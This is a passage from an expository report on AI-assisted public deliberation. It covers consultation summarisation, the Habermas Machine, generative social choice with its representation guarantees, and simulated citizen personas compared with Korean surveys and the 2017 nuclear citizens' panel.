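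Order does matter in some other summaries. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise European Parliament debates and found that the summaries systematically left out speeches from the middle of a debate. The summaries also represented left-of-centre parties better than other parties, and speeches in English more faithfully than those in other languages.

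The two results are compatible. Hundreds of comments in a consultation may make the same point, so a model that neglects the middle of the list can still find that point elsewhere. A speech or a rare comment appears only once, so the model can miss it. If order affected only the rare comments, an average over all comments would hardly change, so it is still sensible to shuffle the responses. The Department for Transport does this in CAT, which has a model list themes several times from differently ordered copies of the responses and then merges the lists. Repeating the analysis improved the themes.

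### Changing how the summary is made

The simplest remedy, asking the model to be fair, does not work well. Cunningham and colleagues told the model to give equal attention to all speakers, and the biases remained.

Splitting the task into steps worked better. The model first filled in the same form for every speech, recording the issue, the speaker's position, arguments and proposals, and a few quotations. It then wrote the summary from the forms. In a second version, it first summarised all the positions together, then all the arguments, and so on. Both methods significantly reduced the effect of speaking order in all five models, probably because a speech in the middle now had as complete a record as any other. The differences between parties and between languages persisted.

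An organiser can also group similar opinions first and summarise each cluster separately. A small group of opinions then gets its own summary, but only if the software identifies it as a cluster. The Department for Transport tried four clustering methods while developing CAT, and the methods found between 58 and 81 percent of the themes that people had identified. One method requires each cluster to contain a minimum share of the responses, which could exclude the smallest groups before summarising begins. The department chose language models throughout because they found themes more consistently and were easier to extend.

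If the organiser already knows the groups, the software can summarise each one separately. *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives* (2024) takes this approach to political writing, and warns that invented or distorted details could make readers misunderstand their opponents. CAT can similarly extract separate themes for organisations and members of the public, or for people who agree and disagree with a proposal. In the earlier bus-lane example, a separate list for wheelchair users would keep their complaint about the stop from competing with thousands of comments about traffic, but the council would have to ask respondents whether they use a wheelchair.

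A coverage rule can also apply to views whose holders nobody identified in advance. CAT has a separate step that looks for rare themes with high policy relevance, which the department calls "golden insights". Officials ended up with 749 of these in the live trials, and 90 percent had been in CAT's first output. But the officials started from that output, and the figure does not account for rare themes that both they and CAT missed. The blind test did not separate rare themes from common ones.

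### Letting people check the result

Nesta's *AI Social Readiness Advisory Label Report* (2025) describes how 144 members of the British public discussed Consult in small groups. By the end, 67 percent thought the tool would benefit consultations, and 85 percent called human oversight a necessary safeguard. Some doubted that a model would understand slang, sarcasm or emotional language. They also thought officials should check more responses for more important decisions.

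The number of responses reviewers read matters a great deal for small groups. The Department for Transport gives its reviewers a calculator for deciding how many to read. In one example with 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each present in at least 5 percent of responses, reading 120 is enough to be about 95 percent sure of seeing every theme. But reviewers who read 120 have a 30 percent chance of missing a point that only 50 people made. They would have to read about 300 to be 95 percent sure of seeing it at least once, which would take 3 to 15 hours at the department's reported pace.

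Links from the summary to the original responses let readers check more quickly that a sentence has support. Consult's dashboard has these links, and CAT's users liked its record of how it merged its first themes into the final ones. But to find what the summary omits, officials need a list of the responses that no theme covers. In the benefits consultation, Consult could not choose "none of the above", but the human reviewers could, and did so for 4.5 percent of answers in the main phase, or about 3,200. The Incubator for AI takes this as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but those answers would be a good place to look for uncommon ones.

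As in moderation, the model's confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes. The Department for Transport examined the probabilities its model gave to each decision about a theme and found that they were always close to certainty, even for decisions that reviewers thought were wrong.

Respondents could also check the summary themselves, provided they know how officials produced it. The Independent Commission that called for evidence on the water industry disclosed in its interim summary that its staff had used a government AI tool to identify themes. Few consultations then show respondents a draft, but some systems that write a statement for a group let participants criticise it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should support citizens' judgement, not replace it, and they list preserving minority perspectives among the hard parts of summarising at scale.

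DeliberationBank shows that large numbers of people can do this kind of checking, although its raters judged summaries of other people's opinions. A council could send its draft to a random sample of respondents and to everyone whose answer fitted no theme, and ask whether it includes their point. Using DeliberationJudge to predict their replies would be cheaper, but the judge is much less reliable on questions it was not trained on, and most consultations are about something new. Its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on school phone bans and flexible work, which were not in its training data.

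## Systems that write a statement for the whole group

The Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind, writes one statement that a small group should be able to endorse, and lets the members criticise the text and vote on it. Generative social choice, a method developed mainly at Harvard, produces several statements, which may contradict one another, and assigns each participant to one of them.

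Both designs use a language model to predict how people would rate text they have not seen, whereas bridging on X scores notes from ratings people have given. Software can therefore compare far more drafts than anyone would read. But when a prediction is wrong, the software counts a vote that the person would not have cast.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modelled the system on a mediator who meets each party privately and then proposes a text. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

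1. Each participant has five minutes to write a private paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model reads all the paragraphs and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election and keeps the winner. The system repeats the drafting and the election to produce several winners.
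5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and a real election selects one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the selected statement. The system drafts new statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first statement, and the group votes again. Finally, everyone chooses between the original and the revised statement.

The researchers trained the second model on rankings from earlier participants. It gives each pairing of a person and a statement a score, r, and the gap between two scores determines how likely the person is to prefer one statement to the other:

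probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

According to the essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

Both the simulated and the real elections use the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other statement wins. The method also has a rule for cases where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Near-copies of a statement do not split its vote.

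The Schulze method does not protect a minority. Suppose three of five people want a lower voting age and two do not. Draft A supports the change, draft B proposes a trial, and draft C rejects the change. If the majority ranks them A, B, C and the other two rank them C, B, A, then A beats both rivals by three votes to two. If just one person in the majority prefers B to A, B wins. The two dissenters depend on someone in the majority preferring a compromise.

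A different rule for choosing the statement could help them. An earlier version of the system could choose the one that its least satisfied participant would rate highest, which would favour the trial.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, they recruited 439 participants for 75 groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time and the mediator's 44 percent.

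The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but even after the researchers adjusted for length, participants endorsed them more strongly. Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, rated the machine's statements as clearer and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view.

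*Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, points out that these mediators came from the same pool as the other participants and were not professionals. The comparison also left out the critique stage, so it does not show whether a skilled mediator who could revise the text would have done better.

In the main experiments, 1,692 participants in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds. In each of three batches of groups, people chose the revised statement over the original about two-thirds of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it. To check this, the researchers ran a further test in which 245 people all wrote critiques, then compared statements from a version of the system that was given the critiques with statements from one that was not. Groups preferred the statements written using the critiques.

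Participants also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as if one person had joined the larger side of a three-to-two split in one group out of five. In the first batch, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

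Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without receiving a group statement, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that the statements did more than pass on other people's views. But these participants never talked to one another, so the experiment does not compare the AI with an ordinary conversation. The convergence also may not require AI, since an exploratory analysis found that views converged by a similar amount in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement.

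Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that recruits for citizens' assemblies, had selected to match the British population. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Agreement increased again. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change.

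When many separate groups move in the same direction, the model may be influencing them. The researchers tested whether groups moved more towards a position when more of their statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. However, the estimate was slightly positive, and its margin of error doesn't rule out a modest effect.

### How much weight dissenters received

To measure each side's influence on the text, Tessler and colleagues used software that converts a passage into 768 numbers. They drew a line between the numbers for a plain "yes" to the question and those for a plain "no", then located every opinion and group statement along it. In simplified form, they estimated the weight w in this equation:

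position of statement = (1 − w) × majority's average position + w × minority's average position

In the groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29 percent of members on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The critiques moved the statements towards the minority's position, but the revised statements were still closer to the majority's. If the majority's average position is +1 and the minority's is −1, the first statement falls at +0.42 and the revised one at +0.28.

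This is good evidence that the system did not simply side with the majority. It is weaker evidence that dissenters' arguments survived, because the line measures which side a text takes and how strongly, but not the reasons it gives. A vague statement could fall as near the middle as one that explains both sides fairly. The measure is also imprecise, since the positions of people's written opinions on the line explained only 41 percent of the variation in how they rated their own views.

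People's opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it. In groups that began divided, the larger side grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds and the smaller side in 20 to 26 percent. If people had changed sides at random, the smaller side would probably have grown more often, because the larger side has more members who could switch. The tendency to move towards the majority was therefore stronger than the raw figures suggest.

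### Whether approval amounts to deliberation

Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation* (2025), objects that participants never argue with one another. They write twice and judge statements twice, each time alone, and the machine relates their views to one another. He argues that deliberation should let people reconsider what they want by hearing and answering reasons, whereas the machine uses their preferences as input and searches for the text that best satisfies them.

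He also criticises the design for requiring agreement at the end, because a group might learn more by discovering that its positions are irreconcilable. In his reading, Habermas thought people should enter a discussion open to agreement but did not expect every discussion to produce it.

Flechtner argues more narrowly that the experiments cannot distinguish between two explanations for high approval. Participants may have reasoned their way to common ground, or the model may have found wording that people with opposing views could all tolerate. Flechtner does not claim that the result is wrong, but suggests also measuring whether participants came to share an understanding of how the arguments bear on the options.

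A session on compulsory voting, which *Habermas Machine* reproduces from the study's supplementary material, shows that a group statement can hide disagreement. The winning statement acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mostly opposed it. It proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which none of the five participants had suggested. The revisions made after the critiques changed only minor details. Four participants ended up against fining non-voters, while the fifth still disagreed and had dropped out of the later stages. A minister who read only the statement would not know that one of the five rejected its main conclusion. The researchers had modified this session to compare several ways of generating statements, so it may not be typical.

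The best reply to these objections is that some participants changed their views, which suggests that the machine did more than find tolerable wording. Participants reported moving closer to the group's opinion in 30 percent of rounds and reported no change in 60 percent. People who only read one another's opinions did not converge. The critiques also changed the statement, giving dissenters more weight in it than their share of the group.

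Writing privately also has advantages, because shy participants have as much space as confident ones and nobody has to contradict a neighbour in public. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, participants surveyed after the sessions almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues point out that a group statement can describe a disagreement, so people can endorse it without sharing a single opinion.

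The reply answers the charge that the system ignores dissent, but only partly answers Flechtner. People can change their minds because they have understood an objection, or because a fluent statement makes one position look like the group's settled view. Asking participants to explain the other side's best argument before and after the process would help distinguish these two causes. An organiser could also publish the final vote and any remaining objections beside the statement, so that readers are less likely to think the group was unanimous.

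The objections matter more when a statement is used to settle a question than when it is used to start a discussion. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions but see a role for them in the wider public conversation, where people look for information and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues, who are more optimistic about AI in deliberation, make a similar distinction. A council could follow this advice by having residents debate the machine's statement at a meeting before councillors vote.

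*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* warns that a system seeking the approval of a large, diverse group might write short, bland statements. Its predictions of how participants would rank the drafts may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English. These people can still vote on the finalists, but they never see the drafts that lost the simulated election because those predictions were wrong. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so that they can correct them.

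### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that produces a fixed number of statements, called a slate, so that participants don't all have to approve the same text. Each statement represents an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people, and two of the five can contradict each other.

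The guarantee is that no sufficiently large group with a common view gets ignored. To state it precisely, let n be the number of people and k the number of statements. Person i would give statement α the rating u_i(α), and ω(i) is the statement on the slate that represents person i. The slate satisfies "balanced justified representation" if the people can be divided equally among its statements in such a way that no group S, statement α and rating θ meet all of these conditions:

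- |S| ≥ n/k, so the group is large enough to deserve a statement
- u_i(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S, so all of them would rate α at least θ
- u_i(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S, so all of them rate their assigned statement below θ

Here α can be any statement that someone could write, including one that no participant or model has thought of.

Suppose 20 of the 100 people would all rate some possible statement at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. The guarantee is only that at least one of them will rate their assigned statement 5 or higher. The other 19 might all rate theirs lower, because a group of 19 is too small for the guarantee to apply.

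The procedure builds the slate one statement at a time. In the first round, it looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among the 100 people is as high as possible. It adds this statement to the slate, assigns it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets those people aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80 people, and so on until the fifth statement goes to the last 20.

This works for any 20 people who would all rate some statement α at 5 or more. All 20 are still available at the start of the round in which the procedure first assigns one of them, so α's 20th-highest rating in that round is at least 5. The procedure chooses the statement with the best 20th-highest rating, so the chosen statement's 20th-highest rating is also at least 5. Everyone assigned in that round, including at least one of the 20, therefore rates their statement at 5 or more.

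The last 20 people may have little in common. The procedure gives them whichever statement their least satisfied member would rate highest, and this could be a compromise that none of them likes much.

### The abortion experiment

Nobody can search every possible statement or ask 100 people to rate thousands of drafts, so Fish and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write statements and predict how people would rate them. GPT-4o was poor at finding people who might agree, so separate software grouped people with similar views, and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each group.

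In August 2024 the researchers surveyed 100 Americans about abortion, using a sample that reflected the population by gender and 2020 election vote. The participants each wrote between 124 and 1,324 words and rated five example statements. To test the model, the researchers gave it a person's answers and four of their ratings and asked it to predict the fifth. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 87 percent of the time.

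The resulting slate had three statements in favour of abortion rights, one against, and a fifth that expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship and making it less common by other means. The researchers showed the slate to a new sample of 100 people and assigned 20 of them to each statement in the way that maximised the average rating. They also tested five statements that GPT-4o wrote in response to a single prompt containing everyone's answers.

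| How well the assigned statement captured the person's view | Slate from the procedure | Slate from a single request |
|---|---|---|
| "Exceptionally" (6) | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" (5) | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" (below 3) | 1 person | 3 people |
| Average rating | 5.31 | 5.15 |

The ratings were high partly because the matching gave people statements that suited them. Across all ten statements, the average rating was only 2.74. With the procedure, 84 people gave a rating in the top two categories, compared with 78 for a single request, a small difference that chance could explain in a sample of 100.

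The researchers then looked for groups that each slate had neglected, using the statements on the other slate as alternatives. Breaching the guarantee would require 20 people to prefer the same alternative, by the definition above. The largest group that did so had five people for the procedure's slate and nine for the other. All five gave the top rating to a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in every case, and rated their assigned statements lower. An untested statement might have attracted 20 people, so this does not prove that the guarantee held. The group of five shows how a slate can satisfy most participants and still leave out a position that a few hold strongly.

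### When the predictions are wrong

The proof assumes that the model predicts every rating correctly and always finds the best statement. Flechtner doubts that models can predict preferences well enough, especially on contested questions. His evidence comes largely from models that answered surveys without any information about a particular person. The abortion experiment gave the model a long account of each person's views and tested it on a highly contested question, so it is more relevant evidence about this method. But the model might be less accurate in a consultation where people write only two sentences.

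Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, calculated how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose that each predicted rating is wrong by at most β points, and that each statement the model writes attracts at least a fraction γ of the supporters that the best possible statement would. With a modified procedure, a group then needs n/(kγ) members to have a claim, and its guaranteed rating falls by 2β, because the software may underrate the statement the group wants by up to β and overrate the statement the group is assigned by up to β.

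With 100 people, five statements and γ = 0.8, a group needs 25 members instead of 20. If β is 1 and all 25 would give some statement a 6, at least one of them will get a statement they rate 4 or higher. If β is 2, the guarantee falls to a rating of 2, which meant "moderately" in the abortion survey. The average error in that survey was 0.93, so some errors must have been larger, and β = 1 would be optimistic. These are worst cases, and the method did much better in simulations. But Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure using such predictions can guarantee a loss smaller than 2β.

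They also built PROSE, a version that works from ordinary text and limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions from 41 people in the Polis conversation in Bowling Green. PROSE's slates scored between 3.4 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 6, while slates from a single request to GPT-4o scored between 2.8 and 3.1.

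However, no reviewer or resident rated these slates. GPT-4o scored them instead, using different instructions from those PROSE used to choose the statements. The two sets of predicted ratings correlated only weakly, so at least one set must have been a poor prediction of what people wanted. These results are therefore much weaker evidence than the ratings in the abortion experiment.

Large groups are also difficult because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Fish and colleagues proved that if a model could consider at most 16 of the 100 people at a time, no procedure could guarantee fair representation on a slate of five statements. For large populations, a random sample is enough if people's opinions follow some pattern, and the sample does not have to grow with the population. But the sample size their proof requires grows with the fourth power of the number of statements.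 Going from five statements to ten, which would give smaller groups a claim to representation, multiplies the required sample by at least 16.

Fish and colleagues recommend a final check by people when the stakes are high. Participants would vote on the slate and on one another's statements, and the organiser would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a neglected group. This would catch important prediction errors, but only if a participant had written down the missing view.

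### A minority of 10 percent

Suppose 90 of 100 people support a policy and 10 oppose it. If the Habermas Machine wrote one statement for all of them, the 10 could not outvote the others and would have to rely on their critiques and on supporters who prefer a text that acknowledges objections. If critiques increased the opponents' weight in the same proportion as in the experiments, it would rise from 10 to about 12 percent. This is a guess, because the experiments used groups of five, in which even one dissenter is 20 percent.

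Dividing the 100 people into groups of five would give some opponents more influence, but about 59 percent of randomly chosen groups would contain no opponent and would not discuss the opponents' point. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* suggests handling 1,000 people by forming 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in stages. With 10 percent opposed, about 35 tables would have no opponent and 39 would have exactly one. If a table's statement left out its lone opponent's argument, the next stage would have no record of it.

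In a group of 90 supporters and 10 opponents, a slate of five statements entitles each bloc of 20 people to one statement, so the opponents are too few to claim their own. Suppose supporters rate a favourable statement 6 and an unfavourable one 0, opponents do the reverse, and everyone rates a compromise 3. The first four statements would be favourable and would represent 80 supporters. The procedure would then give the compromise to the remaining 10 supporters and the 10 opponents. The opponents would get a statement they find tolerable, but no statement on the slate would express their actual position.

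With ten statements, a bloc needs only 10 people to get one. The opponents would get one statement, and the other nine would support the policy. Those nine might repeat one another, but Boehmer and colleagues argue that showing one statement from each side would mislead readers about how common the views are. They limit the total number of words instead of fixing the number of statements, which produces the same proportions. On a slate of 160 words, 10 percent of the people are entitled to 16 words.

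Whoever chooses the length of the list therefore also chooses how small a group can be and still be entitled to a statement. The wheelchair users, who wrote 5 percent of the comments on the bus lane, would be entitled to one only if the list had at least 20 statements. In a 200-word text, they would be entitled to 10 words, which is enough to say that they can no longer reach the stop.

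## Simulated citizens compared with real deliberations

The Habermas Machine and generative social choice start from opinions that real people wrote. A full simulation replaces those people with personas, so its results mean little unless the personas answer roughly as the public would.

In an encouraging early test, *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, thousands of short backstories based on real respondents to a long-running American election survey. Each backstory listed facts such as the person's race, sex, age, party, ideology and church attendance. GPT-3 then completed a sentence beginning "In 2016, I voted for". The resulting "silicon sample", as the researchers called it, gave Donald Trump 43.2 percent of the two-party vote, compared with 47.7 percent among the respondents, and matched the individual respondent's vote in 87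 percent of cases.

The backstories made this task easier by stating each person's party. GPT-3 correctly predicted the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans but only 53 to 62 percent of independents, depending on the election. Guessing would get about half right. Argyle and colleagues recommended silicon samples as a cheap way to test questions and hypotheses before surveying people, and one of their three studies cost $29. Simulating a deliberation is harder because the personas need plausible opinions on unfamiliar policies and have to change them for the same reasons people would.

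### Drift and flattening

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found that personas' views drifted during debates. They had a model write 40 Republican and 40 Democratic personas, then staged debates about gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. After each round, every agent privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. One agent was told only "You are an American", to show how the model answered without a political role.

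The neutral agent hardly changed its ratings, and the partisans moved towards it. On three of the four topics it leaned towards the Democratic view, so the Republicans moved the most. The partisans drifted in the same way without the neutral agent, and Republicans became more moderate even when they talked only to another Republican. By contrast, in an English experiment that Taubenfeld and colleagues cite, groups of real people containing only Labour or only Conservative supporters became more polarised.

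The researchers then retrained one model on 2,000 answers it had given while playing a partisan and reran the debates with the original personas. After training on Republican answers, all the agents, including the Democrats, rated climate change as less serious. The outcome of a debate therefore depended on the underlying model as well as on the personas. Majority pressure cannot fully explain the drift, which also occurred between just two debaters.

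Personas can also misrepresent a group before any debate starts. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, put open questions to 3,200 people and to four models from 2023. The models answered as members of 16 groups. Some of the people answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to.

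When asked what life is like in American society, the models often sounded more like people imitating a group than like the group's own members. This was true in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because online text rarely states who wrote it, so a model learns about a named group largely from what others write about that group. They found no such effect when models judged whether a post was toxic, because personas changed the answers little.

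The models also gave a narrower range of answers than members of the groups they were simulating. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. The models often described being non-binary in terms of having one's pronouns ignored, while non-binary participants pointed out that they don't all use the same pronouns. Wang and colleagues attribute this narrowness to training that rewards a model for the most likely text, which makes less common experiences less likely to appear.

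### Korean personas against national surveys

These warnings are based on models that are now old. Between August and October 2026, Jang and colleagues tested six models, most of them recent, and compared their 640 Korean personas with two national surveys. The table gives the results for their main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, which had to choose one of two positions on each question.

| Share choosing the first position | Personas | Survey |
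|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection over economic growth | 90% | 68% |
| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 43% | 54% |
| Adapting to floods and heat over expanding renewables | 97% | 70% |
| Renewable-energy technology over recycling technology | 12% | 51% |
| Flexible work over higher parental-leave pay | 100% | 61% |
| More childcare over a better curriculum | 79% | 58% |
| Tax benefits over cash for families | 11% | 56% |
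| Easier housing loans over housing priority for young families | 98% | 53% |

The average gap between the personas and real Koreans is 31 percentage points. Guessing an even split on every question would have been off by only about 9 points. The personas did worse because they were nearly unanimous on questions that divide real Koreans.

Without any persona, the gap was 41 points. Giving the model a person's sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, and with a full life story added, it was 31. The life story drastically changed the answers to the climate technology question but didn't make the answers more accurate overall.

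A simulation that gets the totals wrong could still show which groups favour a policy more. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women or young and old. The personas matched the direction of the real difference in 49, reversed it in 51 and tied in 10. For example, 32 percent of personas aged 60 and over chose stronger environmental penalties, compared with 39 percent of those under 30. In the survey, the older group favoured them more, by 53 to 49 percent. Small differences in a survey may be due to chance, but the personas did no better on larger ones. Of the 39 differences of more than five points, they matched 14 and reversed 19.

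Personas in the same demographic group also disagreed with each other less than real people did. To measure this, the researchers used three environmental questions in their original form, with eight or nine options, and recorded each respondent's first and second choices. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4 to 8 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 47 percent for two personas matched in the same way, even though the personas had different life stories.

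This sameness can hide minority views. Suppose a tenth of older women with little schooling oppose a policy and the rest support it. If the model treats their age, sex and education as the reason for supporting it, every persona with those traits will support the policy. Adding more of these personas makes the sample larger but still leaves out the opponents.

The large gap appeared across several models and ways of asking. The six models missed the surveys by 23 to 31 points on average, and none got the direction right for more than 51 of the 110 differences between groups. GPT-6-sol also missed by 31 points when the researchers let it answer more randomly. American personas missed real surveys by 33 points on five questions about subjects such as abortion and energy.

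### Debates in which nobody hears anyone else

Many agents changed sides in the simulated debates, but the final splits were nearly the same when Jang and colleagues reran the debates as "sealed monologues", in which each agent read only its own earlier turns. For GPT-6-sol, the results often matched exactly. On environmental protection against economic growth, rooms that began evenly split ended with an average of 5.7 of the six agents favouring the environment, both in the debates and in the monologues. On tax benefits against cash, an average of 0.05 agents favoured tax benefits in both. The largest difference was on environmental penalties, which an average of 2.5 agents supported after a debate and 1.95 after a monologue.

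About half of the agents changed sides because, on most questions, one side kept its three agents and won over nearly all of the other three. The winning side was the one that most personas had favoured in the first survey. Rooms that began unanimous usually ended with much the same views as balanced ones, sometimes with a majority for a position that no agent had held at the start. As in the experiments by Taubenfeld and colleagues, the agents seem to have returned to an answer that the model already favoured.

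Repeating the question did not have this effect. When the agents answered the survey repeatedly without speaking, 16 percent of their answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split. This suggests that the writing caused the effect.

Other agents had some influence. For GPT-6-sol, the gap between a debate and a monologue with the same personas was about a third of an agent larger than the gap between two monologues. Most of the extra third came from the question about penalties, the only one of the eight on which the personas had been fairly evenly divided. Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-flash was the only model whose debates and monologues had measurably different average outcomes.

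A one-sentence reminder of the side an agent had chosen had a much larger effect than the other agents did. When the researchers gave each agent this reminder in its first speaking turn, no GPT-6-sol agent changed sides, and between 1 and 15 percent of agents did in the other five models. An organiser could therefore report that deliberation had changed half of the participants' minds or almost none, depending on whether the prompt contained the reminder.

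Reading the transcripts would not reveal the difference. When two other models rated the debates for justification, respect and responsiveness, those in which no agent had changed its mind scored at least as high as those in which many had. The sealed monologues also scored at least as high as the debates on justification and respect.

### The 2017 nuclear poll

South Korea had already held a real deliberation that the researchers could compare with their agents. In 2017 President Moon Jae-in halted construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and asked a panel of citizens whether to resume it. According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies in public participation, organisers surveyed 20,000 people and invited 500, of whom 471 completed the 33-day programme. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook and 11 online lectures, and could question experts on both sides.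 They then spent three days together, alternating between presentations, discussions in groups of nine or ten, and questions.

Jung (2017) reported in *59.5% vs 40.5% for resumption of nuclear project* that the panel voted by 59.5 to 40.5 percent to resume construction. Jang and colleagues used a survey that also let people remain undecided. Among those who chose a side, support for resuming was 57.0 percent at the start, 59.3 percent after people had studied the materials, and 59.2 percent at the end.

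These figures leave out the undecided, so they make the panel look more settled than it was. The undecided fell from 35.8 percent of the panel at first to 3.3 percent at the end. As a share of the whole panel, support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 percent, and support for halting rose from about 28 to 39 percent. The people who made up their minds during the process split in nearly the same proportion as those who already had an opinion.

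For the simulation, the researchers built 498 agents, each with the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of one person who had answered the first survey. The agents took an initial survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and then debated in the same way as the other personas. The table shows support for resuming among those who chose a side.

| | First survey | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
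|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0% | 41.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 47.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7% | 34.0% | 30.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4% | 34.7% | 36.9% | 45.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% | 48.6% |

All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, including the two that had begun with large majorities for resuming it. The real citizens recommended resuming construction, so a government that relied on any of these simulations would have received the opposite recommendation.

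When asked directly, all six models correctly answered that the panel had recommended resuming construction, so ignorance of the outcome does not explain the error. The researchers also tried giving the plant a fictional name, in case this knowledge was affecting the agents, but that brought no model more than two points closer to the panel.

The comparison of opinion changes is not entirely fair, because the agents had only a few short speaking turns, while the people had a month of study and three days of meetings. A simulation with the full sourcebook might have produced different changes. The first survey is a better test, since neither the people nor the agents had seen the materials. In that survey, five of the six models differed from the panel by more than chance would explain.

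The models did better at ranking groups. Real respondents showed 21 differences of more than five points between groups defined by sex, age, region or party. The agents got the direction of 17 to 21 of these right, depending on the model. One likely reason is that the agents' profiles named a party, as GPT-3's backstories had, whereas the 640 personas did not. But even the most accurate models were off by 10 points on a typical group's level of support.

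The researchers also tested whether it mattered who made an argument. They showed each agent a statement against its current position and varied only the label naming its source. GPT-6-sol agents switched sides 93 percent of the time when the statement was labeled as their own last turn, 75 percent when it had no label, 34 percent when it was attributed to an expert, and 18 percent when it was attributed to another participant in the group.

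People in real discussions appear to respond to one another more than simulated citizens do. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analysed 6,232 statements from a deliberation with 617 participants in 116 groups. Support voiced during a discussion strongly predicted how the group's opinion shifted afterwards, especially when speakers justified it well. This is a correlation, so speakers may partly have been expressing a change already under way.

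### Measuring agreement on reasons

Besides changing opinions, deliberation can help people better understand how each other's values lead to different policies, even if they still disagree at the end. Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science, to test for this shared understanding.

Each participant rates a list of considerations, typically 20 to 40 statements about values and facts, and then ranks a few policies. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates two correlations, one between their ratings of the considerations and one between their policy rankings. A correlation of 1 means complete agreement in order, and −1 means opposite orders. The index depends on the gap between the two correlations:

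index = 1 − (2 / number of pairs) × Σ |correlation on considerations − correlation on policies|

Three people form three pairs. In this invented example, their gaps are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1:

| Pair | Considerations | Policies | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Ana and Chris | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ben and Chris | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gaps add up to 0.9, so the index is 1 − (2/3) × 0.9, or 0.4. Ana and Chris lower the index only a little because their disagreement about the policies matches their disagreement about the considerations. Ana and Ben lower it most because they weigh the considerations in much the same way but agree little about the policies. A pair's gap can be as large as 2, which would push the index well below zero.

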